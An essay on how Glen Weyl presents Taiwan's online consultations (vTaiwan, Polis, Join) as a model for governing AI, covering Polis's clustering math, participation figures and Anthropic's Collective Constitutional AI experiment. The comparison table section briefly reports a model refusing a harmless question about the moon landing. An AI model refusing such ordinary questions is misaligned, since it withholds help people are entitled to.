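# Glen Weyl's use of Taiwan's digital democracy as a model for governing AI

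## Taiwan's online consultations and how they worked, 2012–2018

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that Taiwan's online public consultations show how technology can strengthen democracy. He presents them as an alternative to centralized AI, the effort by a small technical elite to build autonomous systems that surpass humans. The consultations began in 2015 with company law, Uber, and online alcohol sales.

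Weyl founded RadicalxChange and the Plurality Institute, two organizations that work on new forms of democratic decision-making. His main collaborator, Audrey Tang, is a programmer who helped the protesters of 2014, volunteered on the first consultations and later became Taiwan's first digital minister. Their book *Plurality* (2024) is named after their term for technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. Kramer's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* excerpts the book's short history of the Taiwanese experiments. Much of the other early testimony also comes from people who took part in the experiments.

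### g0v and the occupation of parliament

The history starts with g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer civic programmers. Kao Chia-liang (C.L. Kao) and others founded it in 2012 because they were unhappy with the government's websites and how little data it released. The volunteers copied information from official sites and published better versions at nearly identical addresses, with a zero in place of the "o" in "gov". Some of these versions became more popular than the originals, and a few ministers brought the designs into government.

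On March 18, 2014, hundreds of young activists, most of them students, occupied the legislature. They objected to a trade pact with China and to how secretively the ruling Kuomintang was pushing it through. The occupation, soon known as the Sunflower Movement, lasted just over three weeks. In *vTaiwan*, Barry (2016) recalled strangers in the surrounding streets debating policy points with sticky notes while technicians broadcast the discussions. Tang, who helped with the live streaming, later stressed that about 20 civil society groups had ended the occupation with a coherent set of demands.

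The protesters left after the government promised closer legislative oversight of the pact. Tang (2019) reported in *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy* that a poll taken afterwards still found 76 percent of the public dissatisfied with the government. That December Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of technology policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked the volunteers for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy. According to Barry, she offered in return to make the popular will expressed on the platform binding on the government. The volunteers had a first version running within weeks and called it vTaiwan, the "v" standing for "virtual".

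### From proposal to draft law

The g0v volunteers' *vTaiwan project (info) page* divides the process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. A ministry first brought an issue and published the background material, so the public could read what the officials had read. Facilitators from g0v helped define the issue and looked for the people it affected. When someone asked a question, the responsible ministry had seven days to answer.

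The opinion stage ran online for several weeks, and the organizers advertised it on Facebook and through the groups involved. In the reflection stage, scholars and officials answered the main points at a public meeting that anyone could watch live. Civil servants and volunteers then jointly chaired a smaller meeting of the interested parties, and a full transcript went online two or three hours later. In the last stage, the government either wrote the points of agreement into a draft law or regulation, or explained point by point why it could not yet do so.

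The first case concerned the law on closely held companies. Consultation opened on February 1, 2015, and the law passed on May 1. About 2,000 people watched the live streams, but only about 20 contributed face to face. The online part ran on ordinary forum software, needed three full-time volunteer moderators, and typically drew a few dozen people. Kao had meanwhile seen the organizers of an open-source conference use Polis to break a deadlock. Colin Megill and friends in Seattle had started building Polis after the Occupy Wall Street and Arab Spring protests of 2011. vTaiwan adopted it, and according to Barry, participation grew a hundredfold.

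### How Polis looks for agreement

A Polis user sees one statement at a time, at most 140 characters long, and votes agree, disagree or pass. Users can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Tang's explanation, in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), was that trolls lose interest when they have nobody to answer.

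Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software processes votes. It builds a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Nobody votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes.

A matrix with 100 columns places each person in a space of 100 dimensions. Polis reduces this to a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The first axis is the direction along which voters differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. People who voted on few statements would bunch in the middle, because averages fill most of their row. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's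 distance from the center by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the distance doubles.

Polis then groups participants using the k-means method, which assigns each person to the nearest of K centers and moves the centers until the assignments stop changing. The software tries every K from two to five and scores each by how close people are to their own group relative to the other groups. The display switches to a new K only after it has scored best four times in a row.

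The last step is bridging: Polis can rank statements by their support across groups that usually disagree, where a simple poll would rank them by total support. For a statement *c*, let *A* be the number of agreements in group *g* and *N* the number of votes of any kind in that group. Small and colleagues define the score, which they call group-aware consensus, as a product over all the groups:

$$C(c)=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g(c)+1}{N_g(c)+2}$$

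Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator sets the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and keeps a few early votes from pushing it to zero or one.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose one group has 200 members and another has 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 200 | Agree, group of 100 | Simple count | Cross-group score |
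|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 | 70% | 201/202 × 11/102 ≈ 0.11 |
| B | 130 | 65 | 65% | 131/202 × 66/102 ≈ 0.42 |

Statement A ranks first by a simple count, but statement B is well ahead on the cross-group score, because rejection by even a small group lowers the whole product.

The ranking depends on where the software draws the groups, as the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, acknowledges in *Group Informed Consensus*. If the software divided the same 300 people differently, so that A's 210 supporters were split 140 and 70 between the two groups while B's numbers stayed the same, A would score about 0.49 and return to first place without anyone changing a vote.

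### The Uber consultation

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013 and soon came into conflict with the taxi trade. It also exposed a weakness in vTaiwan's early method, which Tang said had relied for its legitimacy on all the domestic stakeholders taking part and agreeing. In the summer of 2015, the organizers used Polis for about four weeks to ask whether UberX, the company's ride service, needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car-hire firms.

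A 2022 briefing by Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, gives the usual figures of more than 4,500 participants and 145 statements. The voting records show fewer participants. Small and colleagues count close to 2,000 people and nearly 200 statements, of which they analyzed 1,238 people and 98 statements after filtering. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes each. The 4,500 figure may include people who looked but did not vote.

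Two camps emerged, and the one against Uber was about twice as large as the one for it. Still, MIT Technology Review reported that seven statements had almost universal approval, including calls for a fair regulatory regime, for the registration of private passenger vehicles, and for drivers' freedom to work with several fleets and platforms. Agreement also depended on wording, as members of the anti-Uber camp tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

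Tang took the results into meetings with Uber, the taxi drivers and outside experts. According to Barry, the government then pledged that taxis would no longer have to be yellow, that app-based taxis could operate if they did not undercut the meter, that apps would have to show the driver's identity and an estimated fare, and that companies would have to report each ride for tax. The transport ministry then revised several regulations. Uber's own position took longer to settle. Toh (2016) reported in *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay* that the company was still appealing to President Tsai Ing-wen in November 2016. Tang later described an arrangement in which established taxi companies took bookings through Uber's app.

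Moats and Tseng traced the Uber consultation day by day, using data from Yu-Shan Tseng's ethnographic fieldwork. Two weeks before official voting began, a moderator had already entered statements on insurance for Uber drivers, on Uber's taxes, and on letting drivers work for different companies. The last of these is very close to one of the seven celebrated points of consensus. At least some of the common ground was therefore there from the start, which complicates the popular account that the two camps wrote their own way to the middle as they competed for supporters. Participants endorsed this common ground, which is still useful to a government in a deadlock.

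The camps also look less solid, since the software found four groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third, while many statements kept drawing support from both sides. Moats and Tseng see a single spectrum with two poles where the software saw separate groups, and they note that the yes-or-no wording of the question encouraged a split. The moderator also deleted several long comments that accused the government of failing to enforce existing law. Moats and Tseng concede that their own maps use only positive votes and may understate the polarization. But figures from Small and colleagues also suggest that the camps were less solid than they appeared. The two axes of the Uber map captured about 28 percent of the variation in the votes, so the map left out most of the differences among voters.

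### What later studies found about the method

Other Polis conversations share these features with the Uber case. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyzed 119 conversations, each with at least 100 voters. The software always chooses between two and five groups, so it cannot show that a public is undivided. It reported exactly two groups in about three quarters of the conversations. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes, it matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 cases, and most of the mismatches yielded more groups. The numbers differ because Polis starts each recalculation from the previous result, so the final grouping depends on how the conversation unfolded. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed groups are better. But the cross-group score multiplies values from each group, so a different number of groups can change which statements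 count as consensus.

Organizers have more influence than the word "crowdsourced" suggests. They wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation, and across the sample they rejected about 45 percent of participants' statements. In the more open-ended conversations, the typical participant voted on 15 percent of the available statements. Gelauff also found that the formula Polis now uses to choose the next statement strongly favors statements that already have agreement. That formula cannot explain the Uber result, because Polis did not have it in 2015.

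Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, raises a more basic objection. Connor argues that consensus used to mean something people reached by talking, and that Polis replaces it with a pattern in votes on isolated sentences. Connor calls the results "illusions of consensus" and cites a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis because it could see no connection between the statements the software had singled out. Polis's makers, the Computational Democracy Project, partly concede the point in *Criticisms of the Methodology*, which accepts that it is reasonable to ask whether the tool surveys a population or builds agreement. The objection seems right about Polis used alone, but it has less force against vTaiwan, where the online vote set the agenda for meetings at which people talked.

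The best evidence on how much discussion added to these consultations is recent and thin. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, Yang and Bachmann (2025) studied a December 2024 vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation, with 104 online voters and 44 people at a workshop in Taipei. The workshop participants rated five divisive statements before and after discussing them, and up to 53 percent changed their rating, depending on the statement. On one statement, the average moved from slight disagreement (−0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2) to clear agreement (0.69), while on another it moved further into disagreement. Participants were clearly listening to each other, but they had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. The organizers also showed votes on a screen in real time, which Yang and Bachmann acknowledge may have pulled people toward the prevailing view.

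Tseng's comparative ethnography of vTaiwan and Decide Madrid, a Spanish city platform, supports a more favorable reading. Yang and Bachmann cite it for the view that both platforms decentralized power and encouraged pluralistic policymaking.

### The alcohol bill and the question of power

A consultation changes policy only if the government acts on it. For about four years, Taiwan's finance ministry had wanted to legalize online alcohol sales, but talks between merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups worried about children had made no progress. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they recommended limiting sales to a few platforms and requiring buyers to pay by credit card and collect their purchases at a convenience store. By late April the government had put these recommendations into a draft bill and sent it to parliament.

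Tsai Ing-wen's new administration then withdrew every bill awaiting approval, including this one, which was never reintroduced. Nobody had refuted the recommendations or reopened the dispute.

g0v counted 26 vTaiwan cases by the end of February 2018 and said that 80 percent had led to "some decisive government action". The total was still 26 that August. Tang wrote of 30 issues in 2019, and *Plurality* in 2024 gives 28, with 80 percent leading to "legislative action", which is a narrower category. None of these accounts lists the cases that led to action. The company law and a later act that lets financial firms run small experiments outside normal regulation clearly qualify. The Uber case produced regulations. The alcohol case is less clear, because it produced a bill, which is a decisive action of a sort, but no change in the law.

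vTaiwan's record also has a selection problem. The bills Jaclyn Tsai brought to vTaiwan were ones she was already working on, and the government could decline to put an issue through the process. A high rate of action is weaker evidence when ministries wanted to settle the questions than when they wanted to avoid them.

Several people close to the project made roughly this complaint to MIT Technology Review in 2018. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government did not have to heed its results. Kao warned of "openwashing", a show of transparency without substance, and thought the government should have used vTaiwan on pension and labor reform, which mattered to far more people. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said vTaiwan was not a great priority for the administration and had at times come "close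 to death". Two years earlier, a premier had declared that all substantial national issues should go through a similar process.

Tang saw more value in vTaiwan as a way for civil society to learn how government works and, to a degree, collaborate with it. She thought it suited new questions that only a few early adopters yet understood. Beth Noveck, who directed the Governance Lab at New York University, pointed out that most such projects around the world are not binding. She thought Taiwan's was far more institutionalized than the others and "a step in the right direction". A bill then before parliament would have required the government to support open consultation on digital questions, but in October 2019 Tang still wrote that the government had no obligation to follow vTaiwan's recommendations. Tsai's 2014 offer, as Barry reported it, had not become law.

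### Join, the government's own platform

The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* says that a government unit runs vTaiwan and that agency staff must take part, but this description fits Join better. Join is the government's own petition and consultation website, which Participedia, a catalogue of participation projects, dates to 2015. Tang described it as much the same process with senior career civil servants in place of g0v volunteers. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can file a proposal, and if it gathers 5,000 supporters, the responsible agencies must give a reasoned, point-by-point reply, though they do not have to agree with it.

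By June 2022 people had filed 13,853 proposals, and 289 of them, about 2 percent, had reached the threshold. One early success came from a group of businesswomen who wanted to sell menstrual cups, which Taiwan had restricted for years. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

Join covers a broader range of subjects than vTaiwan, from a hospital in the far south to fishing in a marine park, and its users are older and less technical. It has also used Polis, including for a consultation in which more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers, sexual offenders and child abusers. Voters split into three camps, one of which thought caning was too mild, but the statements with the widest support were about prevention. Officials later considered alcohol locks and confiscating drunk drivers' cars.

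Most petitions on Join don't get such an elaborate process, and Bertelsmann Stiftung lists the lack of in-depth discussion as the platform's main weakness. By August 2018, nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were on Join, while about 200,000 had taken part in vTaiwan.

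## How Taiwan became Weyl's counterexample to centralized AI, 2018–2021

Weyl's interest in Taiwan began with a voting rule. In 2024 he told TaiwanPlus, a Taiwanese broadcaster, that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, had introduced him to Tang in 2018. According to archive.tw's *Conversation with Victoria Camblin* (2021), a meeting transcript Tang published, she saw in a tweet that Buterin and Weyl were working on a funding formula, and she read their paper. She was looking for a better way to pick winners in the Presidential Hackathon, a yearly contest in which teams of officials, academics and programmers propose public projects.

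### Quadratic voting and RadicalxChange

The formula was a variant of quadratic voting, which Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner had promoted in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). Each voter gets a budget of points, 99 in Taiwan, and can cast several votes for one proposal. The points required are the square of the number of votes, so one vote takes 1 point, two take 4 and three take 9. Because each extra vote takes more points than the last, people can show how strongly they feel about a proposal, but they get far fewer votes in total if they put all their points on one.

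Weyl and Tang first talked on video in November 2018. archive.tw's *Meeting with Glen Weyl* (2018) records his suggestion that signing petitions on Join should draw on a limited budget. About 100 petitions were open on Join at any time, and perhaps five would reach the 5,000 signatures needed for a reply. With a limited budget, Weyl said, 300 people who cared intensely might be enough, while a cause that people clicked on in passing might need 10,000 or 15,000. Join did not adopt the idea, and Bertelsmann Stiftung still described the 5,000-signature threshold in 2022.

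The hackathon adopted the rule in 2019, as Tang and Peng (2019) reported in *"Quadratic Voting" and "Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax"*. Voters logged in through Join and spread their points over about 100 projects. One of that year's teams designed a cheap solar-powered device that measures pollution in waterways. Tang said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The web's a threat to democracy?* that most people felt they had won once they saw the tally, though this was her impression, not a survey result.

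Tang also joined the board of RadicalxChange, unpaid, alongside the political philosopher Danielle Allen. By April 2020 Weyl was calling Tang the most impressive person he had ever met. Much of the praise of Taiwan described below came from people who worked closely with Tang, the minister responsible, which is a reason to discount it a little. Weyl contributed only the voting rule to Taiwan, less than the later partnership suggests. vTaiwan, Join and Taiwan's use of Polis were all running before he and Tang met.

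### Taiwan against the "AI superpowers"

Weyl brought AI into the argument in March 2020, when he published two articles with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality. WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* opens with a common fear in technology and foreign policy circles that China will reach superhuman AI first and dominate, because it collects data without the limits liberal countries impose and can direct resources from the center. The article argues that AI is an ideology, so a country can reject the goal of the AI race.

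On March 20, Lanier and Weyl presented Taiwan as an alternative to the Chinese and American approach to AI in the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Civic Technology Can Help Stop a Pandemic*. China and the United States, they wrote, shared a vision of AI in which a small digital elite builds tools for everyone else. These "AI superpowers", a phrase they took from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had the biggest computers and the most advanced programs, but Taiwan had done better against COVID-19 by "emphasizing the social inputs to coordination instead of machine learning alone".

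Lanier and Weyl's main example was the mask map. The government rationed masks at two per person per week and released live data on each pharmacy's stock. An entrepreneur working with g0v, and then other volunteers in a chatroom with Tang, turned the data into maps and apps. The first version crashed under hundreds of thousands of queries within hours, and the government then supplied enough computing power to serve the whole country. Lanier and Weyl credited the maps with spreading masks more evenly and reducing panic.

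The second example was a platform for reporting possible exposure, created partly in response to the arrival of an infected cruise ship. People volunteered their symptoms by phone or online. Other apps let them download their own location history and check whether they had crossed paths with an infected person, without showing their movements to anyone else. They could then stay home or avoid particular places. Lanier and Weyl thought this had spared Taiwan broad and costly restrictions.

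In both examples, volunteers and officials built useful things quickly. Neither example came out of a vTaiwan consultation, although Lanier and Weyl listed deliberation on vTaiwan among the sources of Taiwan's measures. In "The Life of a Digital Democracy", a chapter of their later book *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang report that participation in vTaiwan fell after the pandemic began because volunteers could no longer meet in person.

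### What else could explain Taiwan's early success

Taiwan had been preparing for an epidemic since SARS in 2003. *Can Digital Democracy Guard Citizens' Safety?* (Lee and Kuo, 2024) traces the country's emergency system to a national health command center that the government opened in 2004, which oversaw an epidemic command center with wide legal powers. The state also had health data that few countries could match. Patients had carried smart cards with their medical history since 2004, and doctors could look up records through a shared national system. During the pandemic, that system also flagged some patients' travel, occupation and contacts so front-line staff could identify people at high risk.

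Some of Taiwan's pandemic response was compulsory. From January 2020 the authorities used phone location to enforce home isolation and quarantine, a system called the electronic fence. This is hard to reconcile with Lanier and Weyl's description of a system guided by "mutual respect and cooperation" instead of top-down control. In 2022 the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, concluded that officials had introduced some of the tracking hastily and that it might have violated the rights of those monitored.

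Weyl and Tang concede in *Plurality* that being an island, restricting travel and having an epidemiologist as vice-president "clearly played a key role" in Taiwan's success against Covid-19. They also say that most contact tracing used traditional methods.

The mask map, built with open data and volunteers, still helped with the mask shortage. But it depended on a state that had already rationed masks and tracked pharmacy stock, and nobody has separated the map's effect from that of the border controls or the quarantine. A fair test would compare Taiwan with other places that restricted travel early and had good health records but no g0v. Lanier and Weyl compared it mostly with China and the United States, which differed from Taiwan in almost every relevant way.

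The comparison is weaker still as a test of AI. Lanier and Weyl themselves say that both superpowers first went through a period of political denial, and that the United States had also invested too little in public health. Neither problem has much to do with how a country builds software. Their American example of a technical failure was a screening app from Verily, a sister company of Google. The app fell short of what was first promised and covered only the San Francisco Bay Area. Taiwan also used AI. Lee and Kuo describe a government program that used it to detect pneumonia and allocate medical resources.

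Lanier and Weyl warned that it was too early to declare success or fully understand it. A few weeks later, Weyl was less cautious. He told The Christian Science Monitor that Taiwan had somehow avoided all the major problems of other democracies, with COVID "just the most extreme example", and that learning from Taiwan could help save liberal democracy.

Taiwan's early record held up for another year. By April 2021 the virus had killed only 12 people there, without any lockdown. After mid-2021 the results were much less exceptional, and Weyl and Tang write that trouble making and distributing vaccines led to "significant loss of life", although the death rate stayed low by the standards of rich countries. The volunteers and open data were still there, and were good at directing people to masks and countering rumors, but they could not make up for a shortage of vaccines. Weyl and Tang suggest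 that crises bring out a civic energy in Taiwan that its institutions have yet to make permanent, which may be right but is a more modest claim than the one in *Foreign Affairs*.

### The case in "How AI Fails Us"

Weyl and six co-authors published the fullest statement of the argument, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021), on December 1, 2021. His co-authors included Divya Siddarth of RadicalxChange and Microsoft, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Danielle Allen. The seven said they disagreed on many things, so not every line is Weyl's own view. They attacked what they called "actually existing AI", which is centralized AI in the sense used here. They defined it using the laboratories' own statements, such as OpenAI's stated aim of building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

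Siddarth and colleagues first criticized human competition, the habit of measuring progress by whether a machine matches or beats people at a task. They argued that this steers research toward replacing workers even where machines have no clear advantage, and away from inventing new tasks for people. The economic evidence came largely from Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo, which estimated that automation accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the rise in American wage inequality over recent decades. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledged that this automation did not rely on the tools now called AI, so the evidence concerns a pattern AI might continue rather than damage it had already done.

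Siddarth and colleagues' argument against autonomy was more theoretical. They argued that people solve problems through language, institutions and shared memory, so a machine that works alone is modeled on a false picture of human intelligence. They also considered such a machine especially prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once a system optimizes for it. They preferred limited systems that stay in constant contact with people.

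They argued that centralization follows from the other two. If engineers judge a system by how much it can do on its own, they have reason to put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people in making it. They noted that Microsoft, which employed some of them, had put $1 billion in a single year into OpenAI's development of GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. By their estimate, the ratio of money to people was roughly that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

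Siddarth and colleagues contrasted these with complementarity, participation and mutualism. Complementarity means designing technology to extend what people and organizations already do. Participation means giving people a say in a system's goals and giving those who contributed data or labor a share of its proceeds. Mutualism is the hope that many decentralized projects can build on one another, and in practice it would require developers to report how a technology shifts wealth and power. Siddarth and colleagues did praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it worked on a problem where computers already beat people and its results helped medical researchers.

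The abstract cites Taiwan as a success alongside Wikipedia, and the section on alternatives opens with lines by Tang. The paper discusses Taiwan in a single paragraph, which calls the work of Tang and g0v perhaps the most ambitious application of a research tradition in online deliberation. Besides the consultations, the paragraph mentions a network of citizen-run air sensors. Siddarth's *Taiwan*, an earlier paper for RadicalxChange, reports that the number of sensors grew from seventy to several thousand.

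### Half the population, or one percent

In that paragraph, Siddarth and colleagues also wrote that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million citizens had taken part in vTaiwan and Join. Lanier and Weyl had made a stronger claim in 2020, that almost half the population was on vTaiwan, not counting Join.

| Date | Source | Platform | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Tang, speaking to Weyl | Join | 5 million users |
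| March 2020 | Lanier and Weyl | vTaiwan | "almost half" the population |
| April 2020 | The Christian Science Monitor | Join | more than 10 million unique visitors |
| about the end of 2020 | Siddarth | vTaiwan and Join | 10.5 million "active visitors" |
| December 2021 | Siddarth and colleagues | vTaiwan and Join | "more than half" of citizens |
| 2024 | *Plurality* | vTaiwan | about 200,000 at its peak, or 1% |
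| 2024 | *Plurality* | Join | roughly half the population over its lifetime |

The 2020 figure for vTaiwan was about 50 times too high. The most likely explanation is that Lanier and Weyl attached Join's visitor count to vTaiwan, since 10 million people would be a little over two fifths of the population. Tang has given separate figures of "maybe a few hundred thousand people" altogether for vTaiwan and more than 10 million for Join. She had also described the government petition site, with its 5 million users, to Weyl in their first conversation.

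Siddarth's RadicalxChange paper cannot have caused the original error, because it cites articles from as late as November 2020. But it helps explain the 2021 version, which cites her work. She treated vTaiwan and Join as a pair of platforms built on Polis, although Join is mainly a petition site, and reported one participation figure for both.

Adding the platforms' numbers together is defensible, but describing the platforms as one is misleading. Siddarth and colleagues said they allowed the whole country to make sense of issues "without neglecting the deliberative interactions" that consensus requires, but the large audience was on Join, while the deliberation took place on vTaiwan. A visitor may also have read one page and left. Weyl and Tang give Join an average of 11,000 unique visitors a day, which is respectable for a government consultation site but only about one in 2,000 Taiwanese.

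Weyl's claims about the results have also grown. In the TaiwanPlus interview, he credited vTaiwan's conversations with about 20 laws. That figure holds only if nearly every case g0v counted as a success became law, but the Uber case ended in regulations and the alcohol bill never passed.

### Productivity and power

Siddarth and colleagues admitted that they could not provide "any empirical measure of the collective impact and social value" of the projects they favored. They said that existing research programs did not try to measure that kind of value, and that this was "part of the point". They thought the evidence for the individual projects was good enough to justify taking the alternative seriously. It is reasonable to refuse to rank Wikipedia or vTaiwan on an AI leaderboard, but calling centralized AI unproductive implies a comparison. They judged centralized AI by national productivity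 statistics without applying any common measure to the projects they preferred.

Later events have also weakened the charge. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how fast the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. Andreas Maier (November 2026) described it in "Matrix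 Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2".

Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann proof for much of the way, so a defender of the 2021 paper could call the proof a case of complementarity. But Alpöge also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Siddarth and colleagues accepted AlphaFold because computers were already better than people at predicting protein structures, but in 2021 computers were still far behind people at research mathematics. The companies produced these proofs while trying to build AI that surpasses people in general ability, which Siddarth and colleagues had dismissed as a wasteful goal.

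The economic part of the charge, Acemoglu's argument about the direction of automation, has to be tested on wages and output. Proofs do not settle it, because a company can solve famous problems and still build products that displace workers without making the economy much more productive.

The mathematics does not refute the claim about concentrated power. Siddarth and colleagues objected that a few engineers and investors direct enormous resources and decide what the technology is for, which can be true of a company whether its research succeeds or fails. They linked this objection to their prediction that the technology would disappoint by comparing centralized AI to Soviet planning, which failed partly because the planners could not see local conditions. On that reading, centralized AI would tend to defeat itself. The proofs of November 2026 make that hard to count on, so the objection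 to concentrated power has to be made on political grounds alone.

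## Public deliberation on AI in Taiwan and at AI companies, from 2023

In March 2023, at the White House's Summit for Democracy, Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project began a program of alignment assemblies, public deliberations meant to give people a say in how companies build AI or how governments regulate it. The Collective Intelligence Project is a non-governmental organization led by Divya Siddarth, who wrote *How AI Fails Us* with Weyl and others. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then headed, formally joined in May. The ministry's *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the partners.

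Weyl's name does not appear in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, which describes the 2023 program, or in the ministry's report on its 2024 assembly. The visible links to him are through his co-authors, so the assemblies are better evidence about the methods he recommends than about his own actions.

The program had five pilots in 2023, including one in Taiwan and one with Anthropic. In the pilot with OpenAI, members of the American public ranked the risks of language models that worried them most. The organizers said the ranking would inform model evaluations, release criteria and regulation, but did not mention any commitment by OpenAI to follow it.

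OpenAI staff had also asked Tang for advice. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI*, a 2023 transcript, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked how far systems like Polis work and where they fail. Tang suggested letting anyone help set the agenda online and leaving the search for consensus to a randomly selected group. She also advised committing in advance to answer a fixed number of the top-ranked statements, perhaps ten. Zaremba's colleague Arka Dhar had tried Polis and noticed that nearly everyone agrees with very general statements, but details divide people. Tang acknowledged that such statements are not very actionable, but thought they were useful in the first week as a sign of good faith, and that people would fill in the details if the conversation ran for three or four weeks.

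### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic used the public's answers to train a model, rather than only as advice. Its method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to give responses that fit a written list of principles, the "constitution". Anthropic had chosen the existing list itself, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how staff from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to produce a second list.

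The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the survey company could not track. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had gone badly. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals the training method could not carry out, 275 statements remained.

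Polis sorted voters into two groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by support across both. They kept enough statements to cover 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they expected training to go more smoothly with lists of similar length. The cutoff was a cross-group score of 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to the model.

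About half the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Most statements were not very divisive. But some of the agreement was the kind Dhar had asked about, such as agreement that a response should be "most respectful". The researchers did not ask the public how to resolve conflicts between principles, and left the model to resolve them.

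To compare the lists, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | lower in all nine | higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness rating from human judges | 6 | 8 |
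| Harmlessness rating from human judges | 0 | 22 |

The helpfulness gap was within the margin of error. The harmlessness gap of 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, just reached statistical significance, but a gap that size means the higher-rated model wins about 53 comparisons in 100. The models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

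On political questions, the public's model matched American opinion slightly less well than the company's did. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

It is less certain whether the model followed those rules, since Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of its compliance. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not studied how closely such models follow individual principles in their constitutions.

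*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) accepts that the process points toward a more democratic kind of alignment, but objects that it is a form of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the cross-group score gave the smaller of the two groups, with 386 members, real power to keep a principle out. People who shared an interest but were scattered across both groups had no such protection.

The public's choices determined the principles for one experimental model. Anthropic's commercial Claude models at the time used the company's own constitution, and the participants could not change that.

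### Taiwan's consultations on generative AI

Taiwan's 2023 pilot adapted the vTaiwan process to generative AI. It opened with a Polis conversation in July, which set the agenda for workshops in Taipei on August 26 and Tainan on September 2. The participants were not a cross-section of the country. Tang had told OpenAI that only people who submitted a vision of life with AI in 2040 would be invited to the online survey, and the ministry invited experts from industry, government and universities to the workshops.

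The pilot used AI to summarize opinions. In her 2023 speech *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, Tang described Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that summarizes and translates people's comments. It also has a chatbot that answers questions on behalf of a cluster of people with similar opinions. The chatbot helps readers explore a large set of comments, but its answers are a language model's estimates of what the people in the cluster would say.

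One of the three main concerns in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labor that AI saves. The Collective Intelligence Project said the results would enter policy over the following year, but results this broad are hard to trace to any specific rule.

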